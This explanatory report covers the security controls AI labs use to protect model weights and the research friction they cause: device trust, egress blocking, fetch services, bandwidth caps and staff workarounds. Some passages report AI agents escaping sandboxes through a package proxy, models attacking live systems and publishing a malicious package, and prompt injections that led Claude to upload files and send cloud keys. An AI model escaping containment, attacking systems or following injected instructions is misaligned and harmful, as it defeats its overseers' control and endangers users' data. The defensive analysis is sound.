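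Even in a Red Zone, she couldn't open a notebook and experiment on the weights. Thiergart and colleagues prohibit interactive coding inside the enclaves and require all code to be tested and cryptographically signed before it runs there. This affects researchers who study a model's internal workings, because they need direct access to the weights and often choose each experiment based on the last result. If each approval took a day, five small corrections made one after another would take a working week.

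The draft leaves researchers more freedom outside the enclaves, where they can write and test code quickly on the wider protected network and use less sensitive models. AI models can also run experiments in confined environments. This suits a company close to automating its AI research, the main case Thiergart and colleagues have in mind, better than it suits Ruth.

They say they want strong security while keeping research workable, and that new evidence may change the requirements. They suggest processing results inside the enclave and sending out only what somebody needs, so that the limit on outgoing data doesn't slow people down. They also admit that the limit could prevent training one model across several sites.

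According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the aim is for American AI companies to be able to switch to Security Level 5 within three to six months of deciding to. Researchers wouldn't have to work under all of its restrictions now, but the companies would need to start on the buildings and hardware years in advance.

### Latency, monitors and the monthly bill

A common rule of thumb in interface design is that a response within 100 milliseconds feels immediate. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if Ruth is 6,000 kilometres from her desktop, each keystroke's round trip takes at least 60 milliseconds. This leaves 40 milliseconds for the network equipment, the server and the compression of the picture. At 500 kilometres, the round trip takes 5 milliseconds. A company with weights in a distant data centre can put the desktop close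 to Ruth instead, but then it has to protect a second site, and her large files have further to travel.

Large monitors need more data. An uncompressed 4K picture at 60 frames per second takes about 12 gigabits per second, so two monitors take 24. To fit that into 50 megabits per second, the software has to compress the data by a factor of nearly 500. This is easy when only a few letters change, because the software can skip the rest of the screen. Scrolling quickly through code or rotating a detailed 3D plot changes much more of the picture, and Ruth may see blurred text or a delay. Plots may also need a GPU on the server.

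The servers also cost money. At an assumed $1 an hour per desktop, 500 researchers working eight hours a day, 220 days a year, would cost $880,000 a year. If nobody ever switched the desktops off, the total would be about $4.4 million. Shutting them down overnight saves most of the difference, but Ruth then loses unsaved data, as she does when an ephemeral workspace is deleted.

She also loses the tools on her laptop, such as her customised editor and browser extensions, unless somebody installs them on the desktop. At the fourth security level and above, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would forbid coding assistants that run outside the organisation's systems. An AI developer can provide its own model on the protected network, but a smaller research group may have nothing comparable.

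How much this slows Ruth down depends on how often she needs the virtual desktop. If she writes code and tests it on public models in an ordinary workspace, she may need the desktop for only an hour or two a day, to run experiments on unreleased weights and read the results. If her employer moves all her work to the desktop, she will have the delays and missing tools all day, even when she is only fixing a plot.

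## How does device trust decide which machines may connect?

With device trust, a machine can connect only if the company recognises it and considers it well enough maintained for what it is connecting to. So a thief with Ruth's login but not her laptop couldn't open her virtual desktop.

Google's version, BeyondCorp, is the best documented, because Google has published papers about it since 2014.

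### From trusted networks to trusted machines

Under the older model that Google (2019) describes, employees in the office could open internal services directly because they were on the company network. From home, they used a VPN, an encrypted connection through the company's firewall. By 2011 Google considered this a problem, partly because more of its staff were working outside the office. *BeyondCorp* (Ward, 2014) gives the security reason, which is that an attacker who gets past the firewall has fairly easy access to the whole internal network.

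Google stopped trusting requests just because they came from its internal network. It moved its internal applications to the internet behind a gateway that allows or refuses each request based on the user, the device and the resource. Connecting from the office therefore gives no more access than connecting from a café, and a stranger who plugs a laptop into a meeting-room socket gains very little.

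### One request from a café

Ruth opens the web page for submitting jobs to the cluster from a café. Her request goes to the access proxy, a server between the internet and the company's internal services.

Ruth's browser presents a certificate, a signed file that identifies her laptop, and proves that the laptop holds the matching private key. The proxy also checks her login with the company's identity service, according to *BeyondCorp Part III* (Cittadini, Spear and colleagues, 2016).

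The certificate doesn't show the laptop's condition, so Google keeps an inventory that does. *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) describes this inventory, which drew on more than 15 sources, including vulnerability scanners and the tools that manage staff computers, and took in about three million changes a day. A laptop's record includes its owner, operating system version, installed software and latest security scan result.

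Another program uses this record to give the laptop a trust tier. For a high tier, Google might require an encrypted disk, the latest security patches, working management software and no contradictions between the sources. The program assigns the tier in advance, so the proxy doesn't have to inspect the laptop when Ruth clicks. A change usually reached Google's gateways in less than a second, but could take several minutes if the inventory had to poll the source.

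Each service has a minimum tier. A laptop without some minor patches might lose access to a few applications. If it lacked a critical patch or its antivirus software reported an infection, it might reach only the services needed to repair it. A laptop reported stolen could reach nothing.

Finally, the proxy sends the request to a central rules engine, which decides whether to allow it. Some rules apply everywhere, such as one that stops low-tier devices from submitting source code. Others cover a single service, and might allow only Ruth's team to use the job page. If the request passes, the proxy removes Ruth's login credential before forwarding the request, so that a compromised internal service can't reuse the credential. The proxy also logs the decision, so if Ruth later turns out to have installed malware, the security team has a record of what her account and laptop did.

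Central rules can change quickly. When attackers could exploit a flaw in plug-ins supplied with the Chrome browser, Google introduced a rule that sent everyone with an outdated copy to a page of update instructions. It was in force across the company within 30 minutes.

### Why the private key belongs in a chip

If the laptop's private key is an ordinary file, malware can copy it, and the attacker's computer can then pass itself off as Ruth's. A security chip, such as the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) in many PCs, prevents this by keeping the key inside it. The chip uses the key to sign data for each new connection but never releases it, so somebody who copies the whole disk still can't produce the signature. Cittadini and colleagues say the certificate is impossible to clone only if the key is in secure hardware of this kind.

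If the same certificate appears on another machine, the serial numbers and other identifiers won't match the inventory, and Google lowers the trust tier. It does the same if it suspects that a key has leaked. Even an attacker who stole the key that Google uses to issue certificates couldn't use it alone to make a laptop trusted, because a new certificate has no effect until the inventory lists the device.

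### The stolen session at CircleCI

CircleCI, which runs CI for other companies, suffered the kind of attack that device trust is meant to stop. On 16 December 2022 malware infected an engineer's laptop, and the antivirus software missed it. According to CircleCI (2023), the malware stole a session cookie, which a browser sends with each request to keep the user logged in. The cookie came from a login that had already passed two-factor authentication.

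From another location, the attacker used the cookie to impersonate the engineer, whose job included creating access tokens for production systems. On 22 December the attacker copied customers' keys, tokens and environment variables. The data was encrypted, but the attacker also took the encryption keys from a running program.

A customer reported suspicious activity on 29 December. CircleCI shut off the engineer's access on 4 January, 19 days after the infection, and told its customers to replace all the secrets they had stored with it. By the time it published its report, fewer than five customers had told it of break-ins to their other systems.

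If CircleCI's systems had required proof that the connecting machine held the laptop's private key, the stolen session cookie wouldn't have been enough to get in. The attacker would have had to work through the infected laptop, where CircleCI would have had another chance to notice the intrusion. CircleCI added authentication steps for the few employees who kept production access, so a stolen session alone should no longer be enough to reach production. It also wrote that the incident was a failure of its systems, not of one employee.

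### Browser sessions tied to one device

Websites can now use Chrome's Device Bound Session Credentials to make stolen cookies less useful. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) explains that Chrome creates a key pair in the laptop's security chip for each session. The website issues short-lived cookies, and Chrome must prove it still has the private key to get a new one. A thief can use a copied cookie until it expires but can't renew it on another machine.

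Ackerman and colleagues argue that software alone can't reliably prevent cookie theft on any operating system, because sophisticated malware can read the files and memory where browsers store cookies. They report a significant fall in session theft since Google began using the system, but give no figure.

A device-bound session doesn't show that the laptop belongs to Ruth's employer. The website receives only a new public key for each session, which protects users' privacy. An attacker who tricked Ruth into revealing her password and a one-time code could therefore start a session on their own laptop, and Chrome would bind it to that laptop. To prevent this, the employer has to check the device certificate at login. Google is working on a way to bind sessions to keys that the employer already trusts.

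By September 2026 this protection had spread unevenly:

- Windows. Chrome supports it by default. In May, Google Workspace's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced that it was on for all Workspace customers and personal Google accounts, and that administrators couldn't turn it off.
- macOS. Google was introducing it gradually. Scott Helme, who works on the web-security service Report URI, found that his own Mac was in a test group without it, as Helme, in *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS*, recounts.
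- Linux. Chrome's source code left it off by default, as on every system except Windows. Chrome's announcement *Intent to Ship* promises support on all platforms "eventually".
- Other browsers. Punto Informatico's *Chrome lega i cookie al dispositivo e blocca i furti di account* considered it likely that browsers built on Chrome's code would follow, but didn't know when.

Websites also have to support Device Bound Session Credentials. Report URI has offered the feature at every login since 1 September, and Helme (2026), in *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login*, believes this was one of the first full deployments outside Google. That same month, Balliauw (2026), in *Device Bound Session Credentials in ASP.NET Core*, described it as a draft standard with only experimental support in Microsoft's web framework and in browsers, though the description of browser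 support was out of date for Windows.

Ruth's employer probably uses single sign-on, where one login gives access to many services. Each service then sets its own cookie, and in April Google was still developing a way to bind all these cookies to the same device key. If Ruth used Chrome on Windows in September 2026, her Google session was probably bound to a device key, but most of her other sessions probably weren't.

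A browser that doesn't support binding gets an ordinary cookie, and Ruth wouldn't notice the difference. An employer that relies on binding therefore has to refuse sensitive requests from unbound sessions. Google Workspace lets administrators see in its logs which sessions are bound and combine binding with other access rules.

### What device trust doesn't stop

| What the attacker has | Used from another computer | Used through malware on Ruth's laptop |
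|---|---|---|
| Her password | Fails without a device certificate | Can work if the malware also gets past two-factor authentication |
| An unbound browser session | Works, unless the service also checks the device | Works |
| A bound browser session | Fails once the current cookie expires | Works |
| An API key for an outside service | Works | Works |

A compromised release can run on a laptop that passes every check. Patches and disk encryption show that a machine is maintained, but the malicious PyTorch Lightning releases ran when someone loaded the library, whether or not the laptop was patched. An antivirus alert would lower the laptop's tier, but CircleCI's antivirus software raised none.

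Malware on the laptop can't copy the key from the chip, but it may be able to use the key there. It could connect to the access proxy and make requests as Ruth from her trusted laptop. Google makes this harder by checking more often that a person is present at devices that can reach more sensitive data. If Ruth has to touch her hardware security key before submitting a job that loads weights, the malware has to wait until she does. It might then change the job she is submitting, so a second person's approval is still useful.

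API keys and cloud tokens are a bigger gap, because a thief can use many of them without going through the employer's proxy. The malicious releases of 2026 searched mainly for these credentials, so device trust would have helped less against those releases than against the theft at CircleCI.

Besides using short-lived credentials, a company can configure some services to accept connections only from certain network addresses, as CircleCI recommends to its customers. This brings back trust in the network, but only as an extra condition, so a thief would need both the key and a way onto the company's network.

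### How Google moved its staff

*Migrating to BeyondCorp* (Peck, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) reports that Google needed years to introduce certificate checks across its network, and several more before it could use trust tiers to decide which part of the network a device joined.

Google looked for likely breakage before enforcing the new rules. It sampled the traffic passing through its routers to find applications that relied on the old network, then installed a simulator on staff computers. The simulator let everything through but recorded what the new network would have blocked. If a computer's record was clean, Google could move it to the new network automatically. Otherwise, the record showed which service needed fixing.

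The simulator could also actually block the traffic, which let people test the new rules on their own machines and quickly switch back if something failed. Osborn and colleagues write that the simulations also revealed services that were still running after Google had supposedly shut them down.

Once its web applications were behind the access proxy, Google moved over half of its computers within a year. It later made the move the default, one site at a time, except for people whose jobs depended on incompatible software. Staff with urgent work could postpone the move themselves.

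BeyondCorp at first caused 0.8% of the issues that Google's technical support handled, and later 0.3%. That was 30% fewer issues than similar large IT changes at Google had caused. Peck and colleagues roughly estimate that the time saved by not using VPNs easily outweighed the cost of the project.

These are good results, but Google was reporting on its own project, and most of its heavily used applications already ran in a browser. Support figures also leave out people who found a workaround or gave up, and some of the people most likely to have trouble hadn't moved yet.

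*BeyondCorp and long tail zero trust*, a later Google article, reports that employees could grant themselves exceptions for tasks on a list of known incompatible ones. After the early success, management support faded and Google turned off the analysis that had identified those tasks. The number of people with exceptions grew, in groups of dozens to thousands. Google had also allowed direct SSH connections within the company for work that needed high bandwidth, and this exception lasted much longer than planned.

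When offices closed in 2020, many of these people switched to the VPN. Google accepted this as a stopgap, although it still meant trusting the network, and later removed their access to the old network. The article recommends that every exception expire unless somebody renews it and have a named team to support it. AI researchers who move large datasets over SSH and try unusual tools could easily end up among the exceptions.

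### Linux, visitors and lockouts

Linux machines can be harder to enrol than company Windows or Mac laptops. Smallstep's *Core Concepts* explains that a machine without central management software can use a short-lived token to start enrolment, but only if the inventory already lists it. If Ruth builds a GPU workstation from parts on Friday evening, she may not be able to connect it until somebody adds it to the inventory on Monday.

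Command-line tools cause trouble too, because many can't present a device certificate. Google had to write both a replacement for cURL, a common download program, and a small local proxy that adds the certificate to other programs' requests. The proxy saves Ruth from changing every script, but malware on her laptop may be able to use it too.

Patch deadlines can also interrupt experiments. Google might require an operating system update within a few business days for a device to keep a high tier. If the update needs a restart while Ruth's workstation is three days into a training run, she may have to stop the run or lose access. Running long jobs on the cluster is safer.

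Adding a personal laptop to the inventory raises a privacy question, because the inventory lists the software on each machine. SecurityWeek describes a middle ground at Google, where a fully managed Android phone can reach more sensitive data than a personal one with a separate work profile. Under such a policy, Ruth might be able to read her calendar on her own phone but not submit a job from it.

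For contractors who bring their own computers, Google Cloud suggests a managed browser profile, which limits them to approved applications and can apply rules against data leaks. That may be enough for a visiting professor who only needs to read results. A collaborator who will write code for three months probably needs a managed laptop, which should be in the inventory before they arrive.

Ruth can fail a check through no fault of her own, because typing errors and swapped parts can corrupt her laptop's record. Osborn and colleagues warn that if even a tiny fraction of devices are mismatched, hundreds or even thousands of employees could lose access to their applications. Google tests for this with invented devices whose correct tier it already knows.

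Escobedo, Beyer and colleagues (2017) report in *BeyondCorp 5* that Google's access proxy refused about 12 million requests a day. Many may have come from automated programs or strangers, since anyone on the internet can reach the proxy, but there were far too many refusals for support staff to investigate. Google built a website that explains a refusal and how to fix it, for example by naming the group the user needs to join. These details also help attackers, so the site shows less to some users and devices and sends the most sensitive cases to support staff.

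Google also had self-service stations where employees could borrow a laptop for up to five days. If Ruth's own laptop failed a check just before a deadline, a borrowed one would get her back to her web applications within minutes. But it wouldn't have any code she had saved only on the locked laptop.

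## How do researchers get data and models when outbound traffic is blocked?

A separate service downloads the data and models researchers need, checks them and puts copies on the internal network, so a researcher's own machine never contacts the outside site. The blocking is worth this trouble because malware can run on a laptop that passes every device check. The malware still has to send out any credentials it steals, and blocking outbound traffic can prevent that.

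Blocking outbound traffic can also stop an attack before anything is stolen. Sonatype found that the malicious PyTorch Lightning releases needed a program called Bun to run their credential-stealing code, and downloaded Bun from GitHub if it wasn't already installed. The releases also tried to fetch more malware from a server the attackers controlled. On a machine without Bun that could reach neither GitHub nor that server, the theft would probably not have started.

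### Where a network can refuse a connection

Under a deny-by-default rule, a machine can contact only the addresses on an approved list. If Ruth's workspace has such a rule and her program tries to get a file from a website that isn't on the list, the request is blocked.

A researcher's program first looks up a site's name to find its numeric address. The company's lookup server can refuse to answer for names that aren't on the approved list. This is simple and stops ordinary programs, but malware that already contains the numeric address can skip the lookup. Lookups can also carry data out, because a lookup for a name that an attacker owns normally reaches the attacker's server, and the name itself can contain a stolen password. According to PyTorch's notice, the fake torchtriton package of 2022 sent out stolen files in this way. A workspace should therefore have access only to the company's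 lookup server, which should refuse unlisted names without passing them on.

A network firewall drops any connection to a numeric address that isn't on its list, so skipping the lookup doesn't help the malware. But numeric addresses don't identify websites reliably, because thousands of sites can share one hosting company's addresses and a site's address may change overnight. If an administrator approves the address of one dataset site, Ruth's workspace may also be able to reach unrelated sites on the same servers.

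A web proxy filters by site name instead. Ruth's program gives the proxy the name of the site, and the proxy connects if the name is on the list. Web traffic is usually encrypted, which hides the page she wants and whether she is downloading or uploading, but not the site. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can check both, but it then handles everyone's passwords and tokens in readable form. Many command-line tools also reject a decrypting proxy until somebody changes the tools' settings, so Ruth may spend an afternoon on certificate errors.

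The controls work best together. The firewall drops all traffic from the workspace except connections to the proxy. The proxy does the DNS lookups, so the workspace doesn't need to make any outside lookups itself.

Someone also has to test the block from inside the workspace. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* recounts three incidents in which Anthropic's models attacked real systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it on. One model published a malicious package on PyPI that ran on 15 real systems. Trying to open an unlisted site from the test machine would have exposed the mistake in seconds. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that Anthropic now requires outside organisations to use sandboxes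 without internet access when they test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards.

### Approved sites that accept uploads

The LiteLLM malware of March 2026 sent its stolen data to a domain with a name like the project's own. Someone skimming the network logs might have taken it for normal LiteLLM traffic, but a list of exact names would have blocked it. (A careless rule that approved every name containing "litellm" would not.)

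The attackers behind the PyTorch Lightning release put the stolen data in public GitHub repositories. Research groups commonly approve GitHub because it hosts so much research code, and a proxy that checks only the site's name would have let the uploads through.

Anthropic ran into the same problem with Claude Cowork, an assistant for office work that runs its code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The virtual machine could connect to Anthropic's servers because the product can't work without them. An outsider showed that an attacker could use this connection to steal files. A malicious document in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because Anthropic's servers were on its list of permitted destinations.

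Anthropic now suggests treating each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because approving a site allows everything that anyone can do there. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. Its fix was a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the virtual machine's own login token, so a request with an attacker's key fails.

The services Ruth uses most can nearly all receive data as well as supply it.

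| Approved service | How data could leave through it | A narrower permission |
|---|---|---|
| Code-hosting site | A new repository, or a change to an existing one | Downloads through a fetch service, with an internal server for the team's own code |
| Cloud storage | A folder in the attacker's account with the same provider | A private connection to the company's own storage |
| Package registry | A package published with a stolen token | Downloads through the company's mirror |
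| Model-sharing site | An uploaded "model" that contains something else | Downloads through a fetch service |
| Experiment tracker | Files attached to a record in the attacker's account | A tracker on the internal network |

Copying Anthropic's fix for GitHub would only partly work. A proxy could block an attacker's account by refusing any request that doesn't come from a company account. But malware in Ruth's workspace can use her company login, so the company would also have to stop staff accounts from creating public repositories.

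Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists two controls that address the cloud-storage row. One prevents anyone from writing model weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter. The other rejects sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, even with a valid credential.

AI assistants make outbound rules more important, because a person can unknowingly direct one to steal credentials. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher running an authorised exercise emailed a colleague a plausible set of instructions to paste into Claude Code. Along with routine steps, the instructions told Claude to read the file holding the colleague's Amazon cloud keys and send its contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The model's safeguards rely on what the user wants, and here the request came from the user. The company concluded that only limits on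 the environment would work, either blocking the outgoing message or keeping the key file out of Claude's reach. An attacker could adapt the instructions to use an approved site, so doing both is safer.

### From request to use

Suppose Ruth wants to compare a newly published open model with her own. Her workspace can't reach the site that hosts the new model, so she uses the approved download flow.

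1. Ruth fills in a form with the model's name, the version she wants and the project it is for.
2. A fetch service downloads the files. It runs on a separate network that can reach the model site but has no access to her workspace or the company's weights.
3. The service notes the exact revision, because the publisher can replace the files under the same name later. It computes a hash of each file and compares it with the publisher's, if there is one.
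4. It checks the file formats. Files that can contain only data go through, and the rest wait for conversion or review.
5. It scans everything for known malware and for files that have no business in a model, such as programs.
6. It puts the approved files in internal storage, which workspaces can read but not change.
7. It records who asked for the model, where it came from, the revision, the hashes and the scan results.

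Ruth's program then loads the model from the internal address and checks the hash. If somebody later discovers that the model is malicious, the record shows who used it.

If the model has 70 billion two-byte numbers, its files total 140 gigabytes and take about 19 minutes to download at one gigabit per second. If the checks are automatic, the whole process might take Ruth an hour, but a file that needs a human reviewer could take days.

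As with a package mirror, the hash doesn't catch a file that was malicious from the start.

The form can also leak data. If it accepted any web address, malware could enter the address of an attacker's site with a stolen key at the end, and the fetch service would send the key to the attacker. Ruth should therefore choose from a list of approved sites and publishers, and the service should build the address itself.

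Any server that connects the internal network to the internet is also a target. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents escaped through a package proxy. The fetch service is safer if it is split into two parts. One downloads files from the internet into a holding area, and the other collects them for the internal network. The two parts never connect to each other, so an attacker who controls the outer one still can't contact Ruth's workspace directly.

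Checks for malicious code also miss text that targets an AI assistant. Anthropic says that pinning versions, verifying signatures and reviewing source code don't stop prompt injection, in which an AI system follows instructions hidden in outside text. If Ruth asks her coding assistant to summarise a dataset's description, the assistant may read instructions that no virus scanner would flag. If it follows them, the outbound rules still limit where it can send data.

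### Why opening a model can run a program

Many PyTorch models, especially older ones, come as pickle files. Pickle is Python's standard way of saving an object, such as a table or a trained model, so that another program can load it later. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and whoever made the file can include instructions that call functions from any library on the machine. A researcher may think she is only loading numbers, but the file can run a command under her account, with access to everything she can open.

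Safetensors, a format designed to avoid this, stores only arrays of numbers. The file starts with a header that lists each array's name, number type, shape and position, and the numbers come after it. A loader reads the header and copies the numbers into memory. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so an attacker would have to find a bug in the loader, which is much harder than adding a line to a pickle file.

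Since version 2.6, PyTorch's standard loading function has by default blocked pickle instructions outside a short approved list. This protects Ruth if she uses version 2.6 or later and leaves the default alone. But research code often pins an older version, and when a model fails to load, people on forums often advise turning the protection off.

The fetch service can convert pickle files for Ruth. It opens each file on a throwaway machine with no credentials or network connection, so there is nothing for a hidden command to steal, and then saves the numbers as safetensors. The conversion may lose other things in the file, such as the settings and progress of a half-finished training run, so she might be able to use the converted model but not continue training it.

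Safetensors doesn't make a whole download safe. A model with an unusual design often comes with its own Python code, which Ruth has to run to use the model, and a dataset may include a loading script. Both deserve the same treatment as an unknown package, such as a first run in a workspace without credentials. File checks also can't show how a model will behave. If a model had been trained to write insecure code in certain situations, its file would look like any other.

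### Limits on outgoing volume

A cap on outbound bandwidth protects large model weights even if a thief finds an approved site that accepts uploads. If an organization limits all traffic leaving its research network to one megabit per second, sending one terabyte of weights takes about 93 days. The cap does not protect small files such as credentials, because a 10-kilobyte file takes only 0.08 seconds to send.

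| What leaves | At 1 megabit per second | At 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Credential file, 10 kilobytes | 0.08 seconds | Under a thousandth of a second |
| Small trained model, 5 gigabytes | 11 hours | 7 minutes |
| Frontier weights, 1 terabyte | 93 days | 22 hours |

The list of approved sites has to protect credentials and short descriptions of training methods, which are too small for a cap to stop.

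The 93 days also depend on where the cap applies. If each of 500 machines may send one megabit per second, an attacker who controls them all can send the terabyte in about four and a half hours, so the cap has to cover the network's shared exit. An attacker can also shrink the weights by storing each number less precisely. Shrinking them to a quarter of their size loses some quality but reduces the 93 days to 23.

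The cap only delays a theft, so somebody still has to notice it in time. A thief sending at the full rate would be easy to spot, because they would use the whole allowance and slow everybody else down. A thief using a tenth of the allowance would be much harder to notice but would need two and a half years, by which time the model would be old.

An outbound limit of one megabit per second allows 10.8 gigabytes a day, or about 22 megabytes each for 500 people. That is plenty for text and a few charts, but if Ruth sent a collaborator a small trained model, it would use the entire allowance for 11 hours. Large downloads would also slow down, because a computer receiving a file keeps sending short confirmations back, which use the same allowance. That's another reason to put the fetch service on a separate network.

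Research machines can have a much tighter upload cap than machines that answer customers' questions, because they have no customers to serve. Rinberg, summarising a paper he co-wrote, explains that upload limits work because weights are very large and text is small, but a popular service sends out a great deal of text. If its servers send 200 gigabytes a day and the cap is 20% higher to allow for busy days, a thief could use the spare 40 gigabytes a day to take a terabyte in 25 days.

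### Anthropic's limits

Anthropic introduced bandwidth limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, to restrict how fast data can leave the environments that hold the model weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls and calls this one more unusual and experimental than the others. Security systems can block traffic that looks unusual.

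In 2025 Anthropic called the limits "preliminary" and expected them to become low enough over time to make stealing the weights undetected very difficult, even for an attacker who had broken into much of its network. The February 2026 risk report says only that the limits make a large theft slower and easier to detect. Neither document gives the rate, which is understandable, but it means outsiders can't calculate how long a theft from Anthropic's network would take.

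Anthropic also reports that setting a limit immediately improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks, because staff had to find out what data was leaving the company's systems and why.

Anthropic doesn't intend the protections that include these limits to stop state-sponsored programmes that specifically target it, about ten other groups with comparable resources, or insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Ruth would be in the last group if she could request such access, and so would an attacker using her account.

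Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it might eventually have to keep model weights on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. In May 2026, its Frontier Safety Roadmap said that early discussions had left the company sceptical that such networks were feasible within one to two years.

The company still built prototypes. In an update on 19 October 2026, it reported that it had spent most of its effort running real workloads in test environments to find out how much the environments would reduce productivity. It had put less work into the matching physical security. It planned to move some systems that run finished models into isolated environments "in the near future". The update doesn't include a figure for lost productivity, which researchers like Ruth would most want to see.

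### OpenAI's network before and after July 2026

The research network that OpenAI described in June 2024 was deny-by-default, and rules on its computing clusters set which outside services each workload could contact. OpenAI kept the list of approved addresses short by using private links, which connect a network directly to a cloud service without going over the internet. The network reached the storage that held model weights through these links. Some higher-risk tasks ran in containers with extra isolation. OpenAI withheld the details of how it detected theft.

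Eight months later, OpenAI (2025) still referred to that description in a report on its safety commitments. The description is now mainly of historical interest, because OpenAI changed its network after its agents escaped in July 2026.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) lists the changes that followed. The company now requires stronger isolation for any workload that runs model-written or untrusted code, including ordinary software that a model's output might compromise. It separated higher-risk workloads from the internet with extra controls, designed so that breaking into one workload or supporting service isn't enough to reach the internet or another internal network. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced permanent access rights.

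The rule about a single break-in addresses the weakness that the July incident exposed. A short list of approved addresses gives little protection if one of them belongs to a vulnerable server with its own route outside. However, removing shared services leaves staff with more copies to keep up to date, as separate package mirrors do.

OpenAI says the work has "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Immediately after the incident, it stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed the workloads one at a time, allowing some to resume and requiring changes to others first. In mid-August, a significant number of workloads involving Astra, its next model, were still waiting to move to the new environments, and OpenAI was prioritizing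 safety and alignment research.

OpenAI also paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks while it tightened and tested its research environments and extended its monitoring. It doesn't separate the burden of network isolation from that of the other measures. Its only figure is for monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches. Employers planning similar rules can still learn from how OpenAI had to stop research and restart it piece by piece because it was adding isolation to a working system after an incident.

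### What a short list costs Ruth

Some of Ruth's tools contact outside servers without her knowing. A text-processing library may download a small vocabulary file the first time she uses it. If that download fails just after she starts a training run at six in the evening, she finds out at nine the next morning, when her GPUs have been idle for nearly 15 hours. A short trial run would have caught the problem. It also helps if the firewall sends back a refusal when it blocks a connection, because a program that gets no reply may wait several minutes and then report a vague network error.

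Approving one site can mean approving several addresses. PyPI lists packages at one address and serves the files from another, so if an administrator approves only the first, Ruth can find a library but not install it. Sites that host large models and datasets often work the same way. A company mirror or fetch service avoids this problem, because only its administrator has to keep track of the addresses.

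Ruth may also lose her experiment tracker, a service that charts each training run as it happens and stores its settings so that she can compare runs. Trackers receive uploads by design, sometimes including whole models. The company can run a tracker on its own network, but then outside collaborators can't see it and Ruth can't check a run from her own phone outside work.

Blocking outbound traffic makes it harder to exchange data with people outside the company. The fetch service can collect a dataset from a university professor's departmental server once somebody approves the address. Sending results back takes longer, because the researcher can't upload them directly. Someone has to check them and put them in a folder that the professor can reach.

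Researchers also have to wait for each new site to be reviewed. If 500 researchers each request two sites a month and each review takes 15 minutes, the reviews take 250 hours a month, which is more than one person's full-time job. If Ruth has to wait two days, she will probably choose another dataset. The company can shorten the queue by reserving human reviews for sites that workspaces will contact directly. The fetch service can collect files from well-known sites without a human review, since the workspace never connects to them.

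Recording traffic for a month before blocking it would show which sites people already use, much as Google's simulator did for its staff. But the record would miss the server that Ruth needs only when she submits a paper at the end of a project.

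## What happens when a control blocks legitimate research?

Researchers who can't work under a control tend to look for a way around it, and the workaround can be less safe than having no control at all. Suppose Ruth's paper is due at midnight and the firewall blocks the conference's submission server because nobody used it during the month when the company recorded its traffic. She can file a request and hope somebody is still at work, or she can spend five minutes emailing the files to herself and submitting from her own laptop.

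### How friction becomes a security problem

If Ruth starts installing libraries on her own laptop too, they come straight from PyPI, without the mirror or its release delay. The laptop isn't in the company's inventory, so if she installs a compromised release, nobody will think to check the laptop.

A researcher may also get around a control by copying credentials. Suppose her cluster token expires every hour and one of her tools can't renew it, so she creates a 90-day key and pastes it into her notebook. The platform deletes her workspace every evening but keeps the notebook with the key in it.

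A researcher can also ask for a permanent exemption for the library she needs. She fills in a form and a manager approves it, but once her paper is out, nobody has a reason to review the exemption, and it still applies if somebody later steals the library's publishing token.

People who do these things aren't necessarily careless. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from “Shadow Security”*, analysed 118 in-depth interviews with employees of a large multinational company. Some security-conscious employees thought they couldn't follow the official rules, so they devised their own protections, which Kirlappos and colleagues call "shadow security". Ruth might encrypt her laptop's disk and delete the company's files afterwards. That would help if somebody stole the laptop, but not if a library she had installed that evening was copying her files.

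*Comply or die is dead*, a related paper, draws on interviews with 126 employees and a survey of 1,256. Employees broke the rules mainly because security seemed to conflict with productive work. Interviews can explain why people bypass controls, but not how often. Both studies are more than ten years old, and neither was about AI researchers.

### The compliance budget

Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees at two commercial organisations for *The Compliance Budget*. They propose that people will put only a limited amount of effort into security, and will stop complying once they reach that limit, however good the next control is. They suggest that managers look after this "budget" as they would a financial one.

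According to the slides *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, perceived effort matters more than measurable effort, and it builds up from task to task. The slides distinguish the effort of failing, waiting and starting again. Ruth might run into all three in one morning, with a certificate error, a half-hour wait for a site approval and 40 minutes spent reloading a dataset that was deleted with last night's workspace. By the time the mirror blocks a library at four o'clock, she may have no patience left.

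Different teams often run the mirror, the workspaces and the firewall, so each team sees only a small part of Ruth's day. Before adding a control, a company should check whether it can remove an older one that no longer stops much. The slides also list slower reactions to friction, such as refusing a company laptop, ending work with outsiders and leaving the organisation.

Seventeen interviews are thin evidence, and nobody can measure how much of Ruth's budget is left. The idea is still a useful reminder to add up the controls that one person faces.

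Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that ordinary computer users are rational to reject security advice because the effort of following it far outweighs the direct losses from attacks that it would prevent.

Suppose an AI developer's controls take ten minutes a day from each of 500 researchers, whose time is worth $150 an hour. Over 220 working days, that comes to $2.75 million. Suppose also that a theft would cost the company $78 million, the estimated cost of training GPT-4. The controls would then pay for themselves if they reduced the yearly chance of theft by about 3.5 percentage points. This estimate is crude because the company would still have its own copy of the weights and could lose less than the training cost, but the thief could also do damage that the training cost doesn't include.

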